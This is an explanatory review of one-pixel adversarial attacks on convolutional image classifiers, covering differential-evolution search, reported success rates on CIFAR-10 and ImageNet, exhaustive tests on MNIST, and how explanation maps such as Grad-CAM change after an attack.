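# One-pixel attacks on image classifiers and how they shift explanation maps

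## Image classifiers, one-pixel attacks and explanation maps

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A one-pixel attack changes the colour of a single pixel to make the classifier return a different label. An explanation map is a heat map showing how much each region of the image counts towards one of those labels. When the label changes, the map often changes too.

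Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels. Recolouring one of these 1,024 pixels can make a network change a correct label to a wrong one, although a person still sees the same object. The heat map for the new label can then have a bright patch around the recoloured pixel, where the heat map for the old label was dark. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) gives early examples in which changing one pixel turned the label "automobile" into "truck" and "cat" into "dog". *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compares heat maps from a network trained on CIFAR-10 before and after an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. The highlighted region moved towards the changed pixels in some images and away from them in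 others.

The clean image is the image before the attack, and the attacked image is the image after it. The true class is the correct label, and the adversarial class is the wrong label the network predicts for the attacked image.

### From pixels to a predicted class

A convolutional network receives a colour image as an array of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 photograph. It processes this array in layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 × 3. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. It then usually replaces negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. Each filter's grid of outputs is called a feature map, so a layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps. The next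 layer applies its own filters to all of these maps.

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the input image that can affect it. With 3 × 3 filters moving one step at a time, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second and 7 × 7 in the third. Layers that shrink the feature maps make it grow faster. Conversely, a pixel away from the border can affect nine units in each feature map of the first layer and 25 in each one of the second. A change to one pixel can therefore reach a large part of the network, though its effect can weaken along the way because every unit adds that pixel's contribution to those of its neighbours.

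The last layers turn the final feature maps into one number per class, the class score $y^c$. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

The predicted class has the highest score and therefore the highest probability. If the true class leads the runner-up by 0.5 in score, its probability is about 1.65 times as high, and any change that reduces that lead by slightly more than 0.5 reverses their order. An attack only has to put one wrong class ahead of the true class, which it can do without erasing the evidence for the true class.

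### Adversarial examples and two kinds of budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who searched for such inputs to neural networks that classify images. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

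$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad 0 \le x_i + r_i \le 1$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps every value within the range of a valid image. For each image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51 percent.

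An attack that aims at one chosen wrong class is targeted, and an attack that accepts any wrong class is untargeted. Every attack also needs a rule for what counts as a slight change. Many attacks use the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value: all the values may change, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step,

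$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the training loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on the true label $y$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, repeats smaller steps of this kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget.

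Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes work. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. Since $n$ grows with the size of the image while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, many tiny changes add up to a large one.

By this argument, a single pixel can have only a small effect. If all the weights have the same size $m$ and pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, can shift the sum by about $12m$. Moving one pixel's three values across their whole range shifts it by at most $3m$. A one-pixel attack therefore has to change a pixel to which the network is unusually sensitive, and the change usually has to be large.

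The L0 norm suits this second kind of attack. It counts the changed entries and ignores the size of each change. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, treat each pixel as one entry, although a colour pixel holds three numbers, and write the targeted problem as

$$\text{maximise } p_{\text{adv}}(x+e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le d, \quad d = 1$$

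where $e$ is the change and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the probability of the adversarial class. An untargeted attack can instead minimise the probability of the true class. With $d = 1$ the solution comes down to five numbers: two coordinates and three colour values. A CIFAR-10 photograph allows 1,024 positions and $256^3$ colours, or about 17 billion candidates, which is too many to try one by one for every image but a very small set compared with all possible images.

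### Origin of the one-pixel attack

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan asked in 2016 whether changing one pixel could make a network misclassify an image. They called a pixel critical if some change to it has this effect. Their simplest method uses images whose colour values can be negative or positive. It picks pixels at random and replaces each colour value with $p$ or $-p$, matching the sign of the original, where $p$ is a fixed number. The method is black-box, meaning that it uses only the network's output, not its weights. With $p = 100$, almost 80 percent of the randomly picked pixels in CIFAR-10 were critical, but changes that large can push a pixel outside the valid range for an image. To fix this, they moved from single-pixel changes to a local search that keeps values in range but changes more pixels.

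Su, Vargas and Sakurai released their paper on single-pixel attacks in October 2017. The only earlier mention of the idea that they knew of was in a 2016 paper by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan. That paper plots the share of critical pixels, and the share of images with at least one, for four image collections, so Su and colleagues are too harsh when they say it had no quantitative results for the idea. However, it tries one fixed size of change at a time and does not search for the best colour. Su and colleagues search for position and colour together using differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions without gradients. Their attack needs only the class probabilities.

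*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published up to February 2026. Morshed and colleagues write that one pixel can "reliably" cause misclassification, a stronger claim than Su and colleagues' results support, since their attack failed on most images in the original CIFAR-10 test set. Most of the reviewed studies use small or narrow image collections, and nearly all of them attack convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues found virtually no standardised measurements on vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, and they warn against treating this gap as evidence that transformers are either safer or weaker.

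### How explanation maps are made

The simplest explanation map is gradient saliency. It measures how steeply the class score changes when each pixel changes a little. For class $c$ and the pixel at position $(i,j)$, with colour channels $b$, the map is

$$M^c_{ij} = \max_b \left| \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{b,i,j}} \right|$$

Some researchers, including Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, use the probability $p_c$ instead of the score $y^c$. This can change the map, because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of all the others.

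Saliency scores are based on derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes, whereas a one-pixel attack may move a colour across its full range. A pixel with a low saliency score can therefore still be critical. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared saliency scores with the pixels changed by their local search on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, where the search changed about 200 pixels per image. Most of the changed pixels lay outside the top tenth by saliency, although that tenth contained on average over 23 percent of them, against the 10 percent expected by chance.

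Guided backpropagation computes the same kind of gradient, but at each ReLU it passes back only positive gradients at units that were active. The pictures are sharp, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Grad-CAM* that they are nearly identical for different classes. This is a serious drawback when the question is why the network chose one class over another.

Grad-CAM, their own method, works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ the number of positions in it. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, which gives one weight per map. It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative values to zero:

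$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

A feature map with a positive weight raises the score of class $c$, so the places where it is active appear bright. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes. The resulting map is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells in VGG-16. Each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 block of pixels in a 224 × 224 input, and software stretches the map to the size of the image. Studies also use the same name for slightly different formulas. Kotyan and Vargas, for example, use probabilities instead of scores and omit the final ReLU.

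Several other methods appear in the literature on attacked images:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among its inputs according to how much they contributed, until the whole score lies on the pixels.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies the result by how far each pixel moved. The pixel scores sum to the difference in class score between the two images.
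- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls.
- LIME hides random combinations of image regions, collects the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. The weights of that model are the scores of the regions.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A region's score is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which the regions could be added.

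Occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP need only the network's outputs. The gradient and propagation methods need access to the network's internals. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) describe these methods as more specific to deep neural networks in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*.

All these methods explain one class at a time, marked by the superscript $c$ in the formulas above. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" covers the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat. Both maps come from the same network and image, and neither is a mistake.

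This choice matters after an attack. A predicted-class map explains the network's current prediction, so the class it explains changes when the prediction flips. A fixed-class map explains the same named class on both the clean and the attacked image. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted them, which the researchers took as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. But these are fixed-class maps, so they show where the evidence for each animal lies and don't explain why the network predicted an airliner.

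### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An explanation map can look convincing without accurately reflecting how the network works. *Grad-CAM* defines a visualisation's faithfulness as its ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but its terms apply equally well to images. It gives the example of a system that makes a prediction while a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, generates text to justify it. The text may convince readers even though nothing ties it to how the system reached its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's prediction is wrong.

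People know where the object is in an image, so a heat map that covers the dog looks like a good explanation of "dog", whether or not the network relied on the dog. Testing a map's faithfulness requires comparing it with what the network does when the image changes. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference for this comparison. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion results was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. However, a correlation of 0.254 is still low, and occlusion is only one way of measuring what a network depends on.

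After a one-pixel attack, an explanation map can be faithful to the classifier without looking plausible to a person, or the reverse. If the recoloured pixel lies in the background and the map for the adversarial class highlights the area around it, the map looks absurd because there is nothing there. Yet the prediction does depend on that pixel, since restoring its old colour brings back the old label. A map that stayed on the object would look more sensible but could miss the change that altered the prediction. A bright patch at the pixel does not prove that the map is faithful, however, because the explanation method might respond to any unusual colour, whatever its effect on the prediction.

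Other attacks go after the map itself. Baniecki and Biecek describe small changes to an image that leave the prediction almost the same and alter the explanation drastically. If $g(f,x)$ is the explanation of classifier $f$ on image $x$, and $x'$ is the altered image, such an attack achieves

$$f(x) \approx f(x') \quad \text{and} \quad g(f,x) \ne g(f,x')$$

When a classifier's output has hardly changed, a changed explanation map is a warning sign. A one-pixel attack changes the predicted class ($f(x) \ne f(x')$), so a predicted-class map that stayed exactly the same would also need explaining. Predicted-class maps from before and after the attack differ in both image and class, whereas maps computed for one fixed class differ only in the image.

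## Search experiments: how the pixel is found and how often the attack works

Most studies of one-pixel attacks find the pixel by search. A program proposes a pixel and a new colour, then uses the class probabilities that the network returns to choose its next proposals. The usual method is differential evolution, which Su and colleagues applied to the problem in 2017. The attack's success rate depends heavily on the images. Averaged over three networks, it was 68 percent in one test and 30 percent in another.

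### Differential evolution step by step

The search starts with 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a colour, written $(x, y, R, G, B)$. The positions are uniformly random, and the colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. About a third of these colour values fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255, so a program has to clip them.

Each round of the search, called a generation, produces 400 children, one for each slot in the population. To make the child for slot $i$, the program picks three candidates at random, numbered $r1$, $r2$ and $r3$, and adds half the difference between two of them to the other:

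$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r1}(g) + F\,\big(x_{r2}(g) - x_{r3}(g)\big), \qquad F = 0.5$$

Here $g$ is the generation number and $F$ is the scale factor. Suppose the three candidates are (12, 9, 200, 40, 30), (20, 15, 100, 90, 80) and (10, 11, 60, 110, 20). The difference between the last two is (10, 4, 40, −20, 60), and multiplying it by $F = 0.5$ gives (5, 2, 20, −10, 30). Adding this to the first candidate gives the child (17, 11, 220, 30, 60), which would colour the pixel at (17, 11) a strong red.

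The program makes this change to the clean image and runs the network. It then compares the score of the new candidate, the child, with that of the parent already in slot $i$. In a targeted attack, the score is the probability of the adversarial class. If the parent scores 0.08, a child that scores 0.11 replaces it, but a child that scores 0.07 does not. Many versions of differential evolution also mix some of the parent's numbers into the child, a step called crossover. Su and colleagues left this step out, so a child may share no numbers with the parent it replaces.

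The differences between candidates set the length of the steps. Early on, the candidates are far apart and a child can land anywhere in the image. As the better candidates survive and cluster, the differences shrink and the steps get smaller. An earlier version of the paper by Su and colleagues has a plus sign inside the brackets instead of the minus. With a plus, the example above would give (27, 22, 280, 140, 80), which has an impossible red value, and the steps would not shrink as the candidates converge.

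This narrowing helps only if similar candidates have similar effects. Su and colleagues plotted the probability of the true class over 100 generations for 30 CIFAR-10 images and 15 ImageNet images that they attacked successfully. The probability fell smoothly for some images but dropped abruptly between one generation and the next for others, as if the search had found a good pixel by chance instead of approaching it gradually.

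A search runs for at most 100 generations, or 40,000 evaluations of the network, but it can stop earlier. In the first CIFAR-10 test, it stopped once the adversarial class had a probability above 90 percent. In the second, it stopped as soon as the adversarial class became more probable than the original one. The stopping rule matters for work on explanation maps because a search that stops at the first change of label gives the adversarial class a lower probability than one that continues to 90 percent.

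Even the full 40,000 evaluations cover only about one in 430,000 of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 photograph. A failed search therefore does not prove that the image has no vulnerable pixel, which would take an exhaustive search.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10: an all-convolutional network, a Network in Network (a design that places 1 × 1 filters between the larger ones) and a version of VGG-16. The networks were between 83 and 87 percent accurate.

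The first test used 500 randomly chosen images per network from a 300,000-image version of the CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle had not published how it altered the images, but the researchers inspected them and found duplicates, rotations, clipping, blur and a few random bad pixels. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked.

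The second test used only images from the original CIFAR-10 test set that the network classified correctly. It used 500 images for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

| Test by Su and colleagues | All-convolutional | Network in Network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, untargeted success | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Original images, untargeted success | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
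| Kaggle images, targeted success | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Original images, targeted success | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |

The widely quoted success rate of about 70 percent comes from the first row. Su and colleagues give that row's average, 67.97 percent, in their abstract and say that the images come from Kaggle. Later writers often omit the source of the images. Morshed and colleagues, for example, report success rates of up to 68 percent "on CIFAR-10". On clean, correctly classified images, the average is 29.7 percent.

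Several differences between the two tests could explain the gap. One is that the Kaggle test included images the networks already got wrong. Su and colleagues treated the network's own prediction as the true label for these images, so if a network mistook a dog for a cat, an attack that changed the answer to "dog" would count as a success. But such images can't explain most of the gap. The all-convolutional network had an accuracy of 85.6 percent, so about 14.4 percent of its images would have started with a wrong label. Even if the attack had worked on every one of them, its success rate on the rest would still have been

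$$\frac{68.71 - 14.4}{85.6} \approx 63\%$$

This assumes that the network was as accurate on the Kaggle sample as its stated accuracy, which may be too generous for altered images.

The nine attempts per image explain even less. On the original test set, Su and colleagues found untargeted success rates of 22.67, 32.00 and 30.33 percent from nine targeted attacks, close to the 22.60, 35.20 and 31.40 percent from a direct untargeted attack.

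That leaves the alterations to the images as the most likely main cause. Blur and bad pixels can reduce a network's confidence in the true class, which makes its prediction easier to change. Su and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the networks are more accurate and more confident on the original images. However, they also retrained the networks for the second test and slightly changed the structure of two of them, so the images were not the only difference.

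The ranking of the networks by resistance to the attack also changed. The all-convolutional network was the hardest to attack on the original images, while VGG-16 was the hardest on Kaggle's. Such a ranking may therefore hold only for the images tested.

The adversarial predictions were also less confident in the second test. The adversarial class averaged between 68 and 79 percent probability on Kaggle's images and between 54 and 60 percent in the direct untargeted attacks on the original images. Part of this drop must come from the stopping rule, since the second search ended as soon as the adversarial class was ahead.

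Su and colleagues compare their results on the original images with two attacks that change more pixels. The local search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan succeeded on about 98 percent of images by changing 30 to 33 pixels, and FGSM succeeded on 91 to 94 percent by changing all 1,024. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack had success rates of 35.20 and 31.40 percent in this comparison, or about a third of the images, although they conclude that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images".

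In successful attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks, each colour value of the pixel changed by 123 to 145 on average, about half of its range. Because these changes are large, the attack's success is not evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up to a large effect. Su and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be unnecessary, since changing one pixel is enough, but Goodfellow and colleagues were explaining a different kind of attack, which changes many pixels slightly.

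### Random guesses and larger pixel budgets

Su and colleagues tested whether differential evolution helped by comparing it with random guessing on Kaggle's images. For each image, the random attack made 100 attempts, each changing a random pixel to a random colour.

| Untargeted success on Kaggle images | All-convolutional | Network in Network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
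| 100 random attempts | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

The reported budgets for differential evolution and the random attack are inconsistent. Both methods supposedly had 80,000 evaluations, but 400 candidates over 100 generations make 40,000, and the random attack had only 100 attempts per image. The average successful search with differential evolution used 16,000 evaluations on the all-convolutional network, 12,400 on Network in Network and 20,000 on VGG-16. If the random attack stopped at 100, the table cannot show how much of the advantage comes from differential evolution and how much from the extra evaluations.

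The random results are informative in their own right. If a share $q$ of all possible pixel-and-colour changes flips the label of an image, then 100 independent guesses find at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^{100}$$

If $q$ is the share of possible one-pixel changes that flip an image's label, 100 random guesses have a 63 percent chance of finding one when $q$ is 1 percent, and a chance under 10 percent when $q$ is 0.1 percent. The random attack therefore mostly succeeds on images where at least about 1 percent of changes work. It succeeded on half of the Kaggle images with the all-convolutional network. VGG-16 seems to have had fewer such images, although differential evolution found a working pixel in most of the images tested on it. An image with $q = 0.1$ percent still has about 17 million working changes, but 100 guesses will usually miss all of them.

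When many different one-pixel changes would work, a search returns only one of them. A second run could return a pixel elsewhere in the image, and the resulting explanation map might also look different.

On Kaggle's images, allowing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.71 to 86.53 percent and the targeted rate from 19.82 to 40.57 percent. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34 and 44.00 percent, but Su and colleagues are inconsistent about which network they tested. They name the all-convolutional network when describing the experiment and Network in Network in the caption to the results. If the caption is right, the three-pixel and five-pixel results come from different networks, so comparing them does not show the effect of adding two pixels.

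### Which classes change most easily

Some pairs of classes are much easier to swap than others. On Kaggle's images, one pixel often turned "cat" into "dog" but hardly ever into "automobile". Cats and dogs were again an easy pair on the original test set. Most pairs were about equally easy in both directions. One exception was that the attack often turned "ship" into "airplane" but rarely the reverse.

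Su and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A network divides the space of all images into regions, one for each predicted class, and an attack has to move the image across a boundary. If most photographs of ships lie close to the boundary with "airplane" while most photographs of airplanes lie far from it, only the ships are easy to move across. Su and colleagues did not measure these distances. Some of the lopsided cases also appeared in one network but not in the others, so they can't be due to the photographs alone.

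For a few images, changing a single pixel could produce any of the nine other classes. Su and colleagues did this with a photograph of a dog on the all-convolutional network, with nearly 100 percent confidence each time. On average, the attack could turn a Kaggle image into 1.8 wrong classes on that network, 2.1 on Network in Network and 1.5 on VGG-16. On the original images, the targeted success rates correspond to 0.3 to 0.5 classes per image.

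### The first ImageNet test

Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network, using ImageNet images resized to 227 × 227 pixels. This search lowered the probability of the true class instead of raising the probability of a chosen wrong class, and it stopped once the true class fell below 5 percent. The attack succeeded on 16.04 percent of 105 images, and the adversarial class had an average probability of 22.91 percent.

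A success rate of 16 percent on 105 images corresponds to about 17 images, and because the sample is so small, the usual 95 percent interval runs from roughly 10 to 24 percent. The sample size is also unclear, because Su and colleagues reported the same 16.04 percent for 150 images in the earlier version.

The simpler of their two explanations for the low confidence is that the search only lowered the probability of the true class and did not try to raise that of any particular rival. They also interpret the low confidence as a sign that the attack had flattened AlexNet's output to a nearly uniform distribution over the 1,000 classes, but a uniform distribution would give each class a probability of 0.1 percent, and the winning class had over 200 times that.

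Morshed and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate from 68 percent on CIFAR-10 to 16 percent on ImageNet to larger images and richer features. However, the 68 percent is the Kaggle figure. The rate on the original CIFAR-10 images was 22.60 to 35.20 percent, which makes the drop much smaller. The ImageNet search also tried fewer candidates relative to image size. The images have about 50 times as many pixels, but the budget stayed at 40,000 evaluations, which is fewer than one per pixel, compared with 39 per pixel on CIFAR-10.

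### A larger comparison of search methods

Su and colleagues expected a longer search or a more advanced algorithm to succeed more often. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested five search methods on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They allowed 10,000 evaluations per image on Inception V3 and VGG-16, and 40,000 on AlexNet to match the original experiment. Their searches aimed to maximise the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true one,

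$$\max_{j \neq t} y^j - y^t$$

where $t$ is the true class. The label changes as soon as this number is positive.

| Untargeted success in Roith and colleagues | Inception V3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| (1+1) strategy with Cauchy noise | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
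| Natural evolution strategy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

Differential evolution's 15.4 percent success rate on AlexNet is close to the original 16.04 percent and comes from almost ten times as many images. The attack works less often on the two later networks, although AlexNet's larger budget may explain part of the difference.

Consensus-based optimisation also uses a population of candidates. It calculates a weighted average of them, in which better candidates count for more,

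$$c = \frac{\sum_n x^{(n)} e^{-\alpha f(x^{(n)})}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x^{(n)})}}$$

where $f$ is a score that the method tries to make small and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the better candidates dominate. Every candidate then moves towards $c$, with random noise that grows with its distance from $c$. The method matched differential evolution to within half a percentage point on all three networks. With 1,000 images, chance alone can produce a difference of that size.

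The natural evolution strategy and consensus hopping did much worse. Both sample points around one current estimate and use the results to decide where to move next, much like following a gradient. That suits attacks that change many pixels slightly, but pixel positions are discrete, so the network's output does not change until the estimate crosses into the next pixel. The sampling width may have made this worse. When a 224 × 224 image is scaled to width 1, each pixel is about 0.0045 wide, but Roith and colleagues' default sampling width for these two methods was 0.001. If they kept that default here, most samples landed on the same pixel.

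The (1+1) strategy keeps one candidate, changes it at random and accepts the new version if it is better. Its successful attacks were quick, with a median of 28 evaluations on Inception V3 and 24 on VGG-16, but on VGG-16 it found fewer than half as many vulnerable images as differential evolution did. Roith and colleagues point out that a method looks fast if it solves only easy cases and the average leaves out its failures.

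The same caution applies to the better methods, but two results suggest that they find a large share of the images whose classification one pixel can change. Half of the successful differential evolution searches on VGG-16 needed at most 386 of the 10,000 available evaluations, so searches that succeed tend to do so early, and most of the others use up the budget without success. Two quite different methods also reached nearly the same success rate, though both could be missing the same rare pixels.

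An untargeted attack can also succeed by changing the label to one with a similar meaning. Roith and colleagues show a two-pixel attack that changes "cup" to "consommé", two labels that could plausibly fit the same photograph. ImageNet has many labels this close, and such a swap counts toward the success rate as much as a change from "cup" to "airplane".

### Faster searches

Much of the later work on one-pixel and few-pixel attacks tries to reduce the number of evaluations (queries). *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) does this with random search. The search keeps the best change so far and tries random variations of it, whereas the 2017 comparison used 100 independent guesses. *Sparse-RS* reports that its untargeted few-pixel attack beats all earlier black-box attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and even white-box attacks, which can use the network's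 gradients. This result covers few-pixel attacks in general, so it does not show how much better the method is when only one pixel can change.

Another approach, OPPSLA, uses program synthesis to search for a short program that carries out the attack, instead of searching for a pixel directly. According to Morshed and colleagues, it needs about a third as many queries as differential evolution, and a program made for VGG-16 also works comparatively well on ResNet18, another convolutional network. However, the program has to follow a template of conditions fixed in advance and can overfit to them.

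Morshed and colleagues describe several other fast methods, but some of the headline figures need qualification:

- RISOPA is up to 57 times as fast as differential evolution. It combines evolutionary search with hints from gradients and needs partial access to the model, so it is not a pure black-box attack.
- CriPI, which looks for critical pixels one after another, has a success rate of 83 percent on CIFAR-10 at about a minute per image. In the review's detailed comparison, this rate belongs to an attack on five pixels.
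- OPA4HR, a method for high-resolution images, cuts the number of queries by about 50 percent.

The review warns against ranking methods by such numbers, because the studies use different images, networks and goals. Differential evolution is the most common method by the review's count, but this does not show that it is the best. The review rates 28 of the 32 studies as reproducible but finds full code for only two.

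A simpler alternative is to try fewer colours. Roith and colleagues note that if each colour channel can take only two values, a pixel has $2^3 = 8$ possible colours. A 224 × 224 image then has 401,408 possible changes, still more than the number of evaluations allowed in any search above. A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photograph has 8,192, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations that successful searches with differential evolution used on average in 2017. Trying all 8,192 changes would cover every pixel but miss attacks that need an intermediate colour.

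### The gap on vision transformers

Morshed and colleagues point out that few one-pixel tests have been run on vision transformers. The same is true for variants such as Swin transformers and masked autoencoders, and for the image part of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. None of their 32 studies measured whether the way a transformer divides an image protects it against one-pixel attacks.

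A vision transformer typically cuts a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A single pixel contributes only 3 of the 768 colour values in its patch. Morshed and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that this could dilute the pixel's effect. One reason to doubt this is that the conversion from patch to token is usually linear, so the pixel adds the same amount to its token whatever the other 255 pixels contain. The next step, attention, lets each token influence all the others, so the effect can reach the whole image after one layer, whereas in a convolutional network it spreads more gradually.

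The review is somewhat inconsistent about transformers. Its chart of vulnerability by image type lists them among the models that spread their sensitivity over the whole image, which reduces the effect of one pixel. Elsewhere it says that the evidence does not support any comparison between transformers and convolutional networks, and its data fit that conclusion better.

The gap in published research may also be smaller than the review suggests. Morshed and colleagues searched for the phrases "one-pixel attack" and "single-pixel attack", so they could have missed tests on transformers described by other terms, such as "sparse attack". They also could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that passed their first screening.

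Attacks confined to one part of the image can mislead transformers when they change a larger area. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested adversarial patches, which are patterns covering many neighbouring pixels, on four transformers that decide whether an image shows a person. The success rates ranged from 40.04 to 99.97 percent, but a patch gives the attacker far more values to choose than one pixel does. The four models had similar designs and differed mainly in their earlier training, which Cools and colleagues found strongly influenced their resistance. A one-pixel test on a single transformer would therefore be weak evidence about the others.

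## Exhaustive search and verification: which pixels are vulnerable

A pixel is vulnerable if changing it alone can change the predicted class. A failed search may have missed such a pixel, but an exhaustive search tries every possible change to each pixel. If the predicted class never changes, no one-pixel attack exists for that image and network. Otherwise, the search finds every vulnerable pixel.

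The cost depends mainly on colour. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has

$$28 \times 28 \times 256 = 200{,}704$$

one-pixel variants, and a graphics card can run a small network on all of them in seconds. The 17 billion variants of a CIFAR-10 photograph are roughly 86,000 times as many.

### Every one-pixel change to 10,000 digits

In *AESOP*, Nam and Kil (2023) tested three convolutional networks on all 200,704 one-pixel variants of each of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

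| Convolutional layers | Ordinary error rate | One-pixel error rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, with 3 × 3 filters | 0.22% | 2.16% | 18.3 s |
| Five, with 5 × 5 filters | 0.27% | 1.02% | 15.6 s |
| Four, with 7 × 7 filters | 0.33% | 0.96% | 15.0 s |

The one-pixel error rate is the share of images for which at least one change works. Because the search was exhaustive, the other 97.84 percent of the images have no one-pixel attack against the first network.

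The most accurate network was also the most vulnerable, but three networks are too few to show a trend. The rates include some images that the networks had already misclassified before the attack, because Nam and Kil compared each new prediction with the network's earlier prediction, not the correct label. This matters little for the first network, which misclassified 22 images, so at least 194 of its 216 vulnerable images started with the right label. The third network misclassified 33 images, which could account for a third of its 96 vulnerable images.

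Vulnerable pixels tend to lie next to each other. Of the 3,949 that Nam and Kil counted, 94.5 percent belonged to a horizontal or vertical run of at least two, and 39 percent to a run of six or more. For 95 percent of the vulnerable pixels, at least ten consecutive brightness values changed the prediction, and for only 0.5 percent was there just one value that did.

Nam and Kil attribute the runs of vulnerable pixels to convolution, which combines each pixel with its neighbours. They attribute the runs of working values to a threshold beyond which the attack keeps working. If they are right about the threshold, these values usually extend to black or white, and testing only black and white would find most vulnerable pixels in a grey image.

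The two outermost rings of pixels make up 27 percent of the image but contained only 3.9 percent of the vulnerable pixels. The central 12 × 12 block makes up 18 percent and contained 43.5 percent. This pattern may not carry over to photographs, since MNIST digits sit in the middle of an empty frame. However, a border pixel also affects fewer units than a central one in any image.

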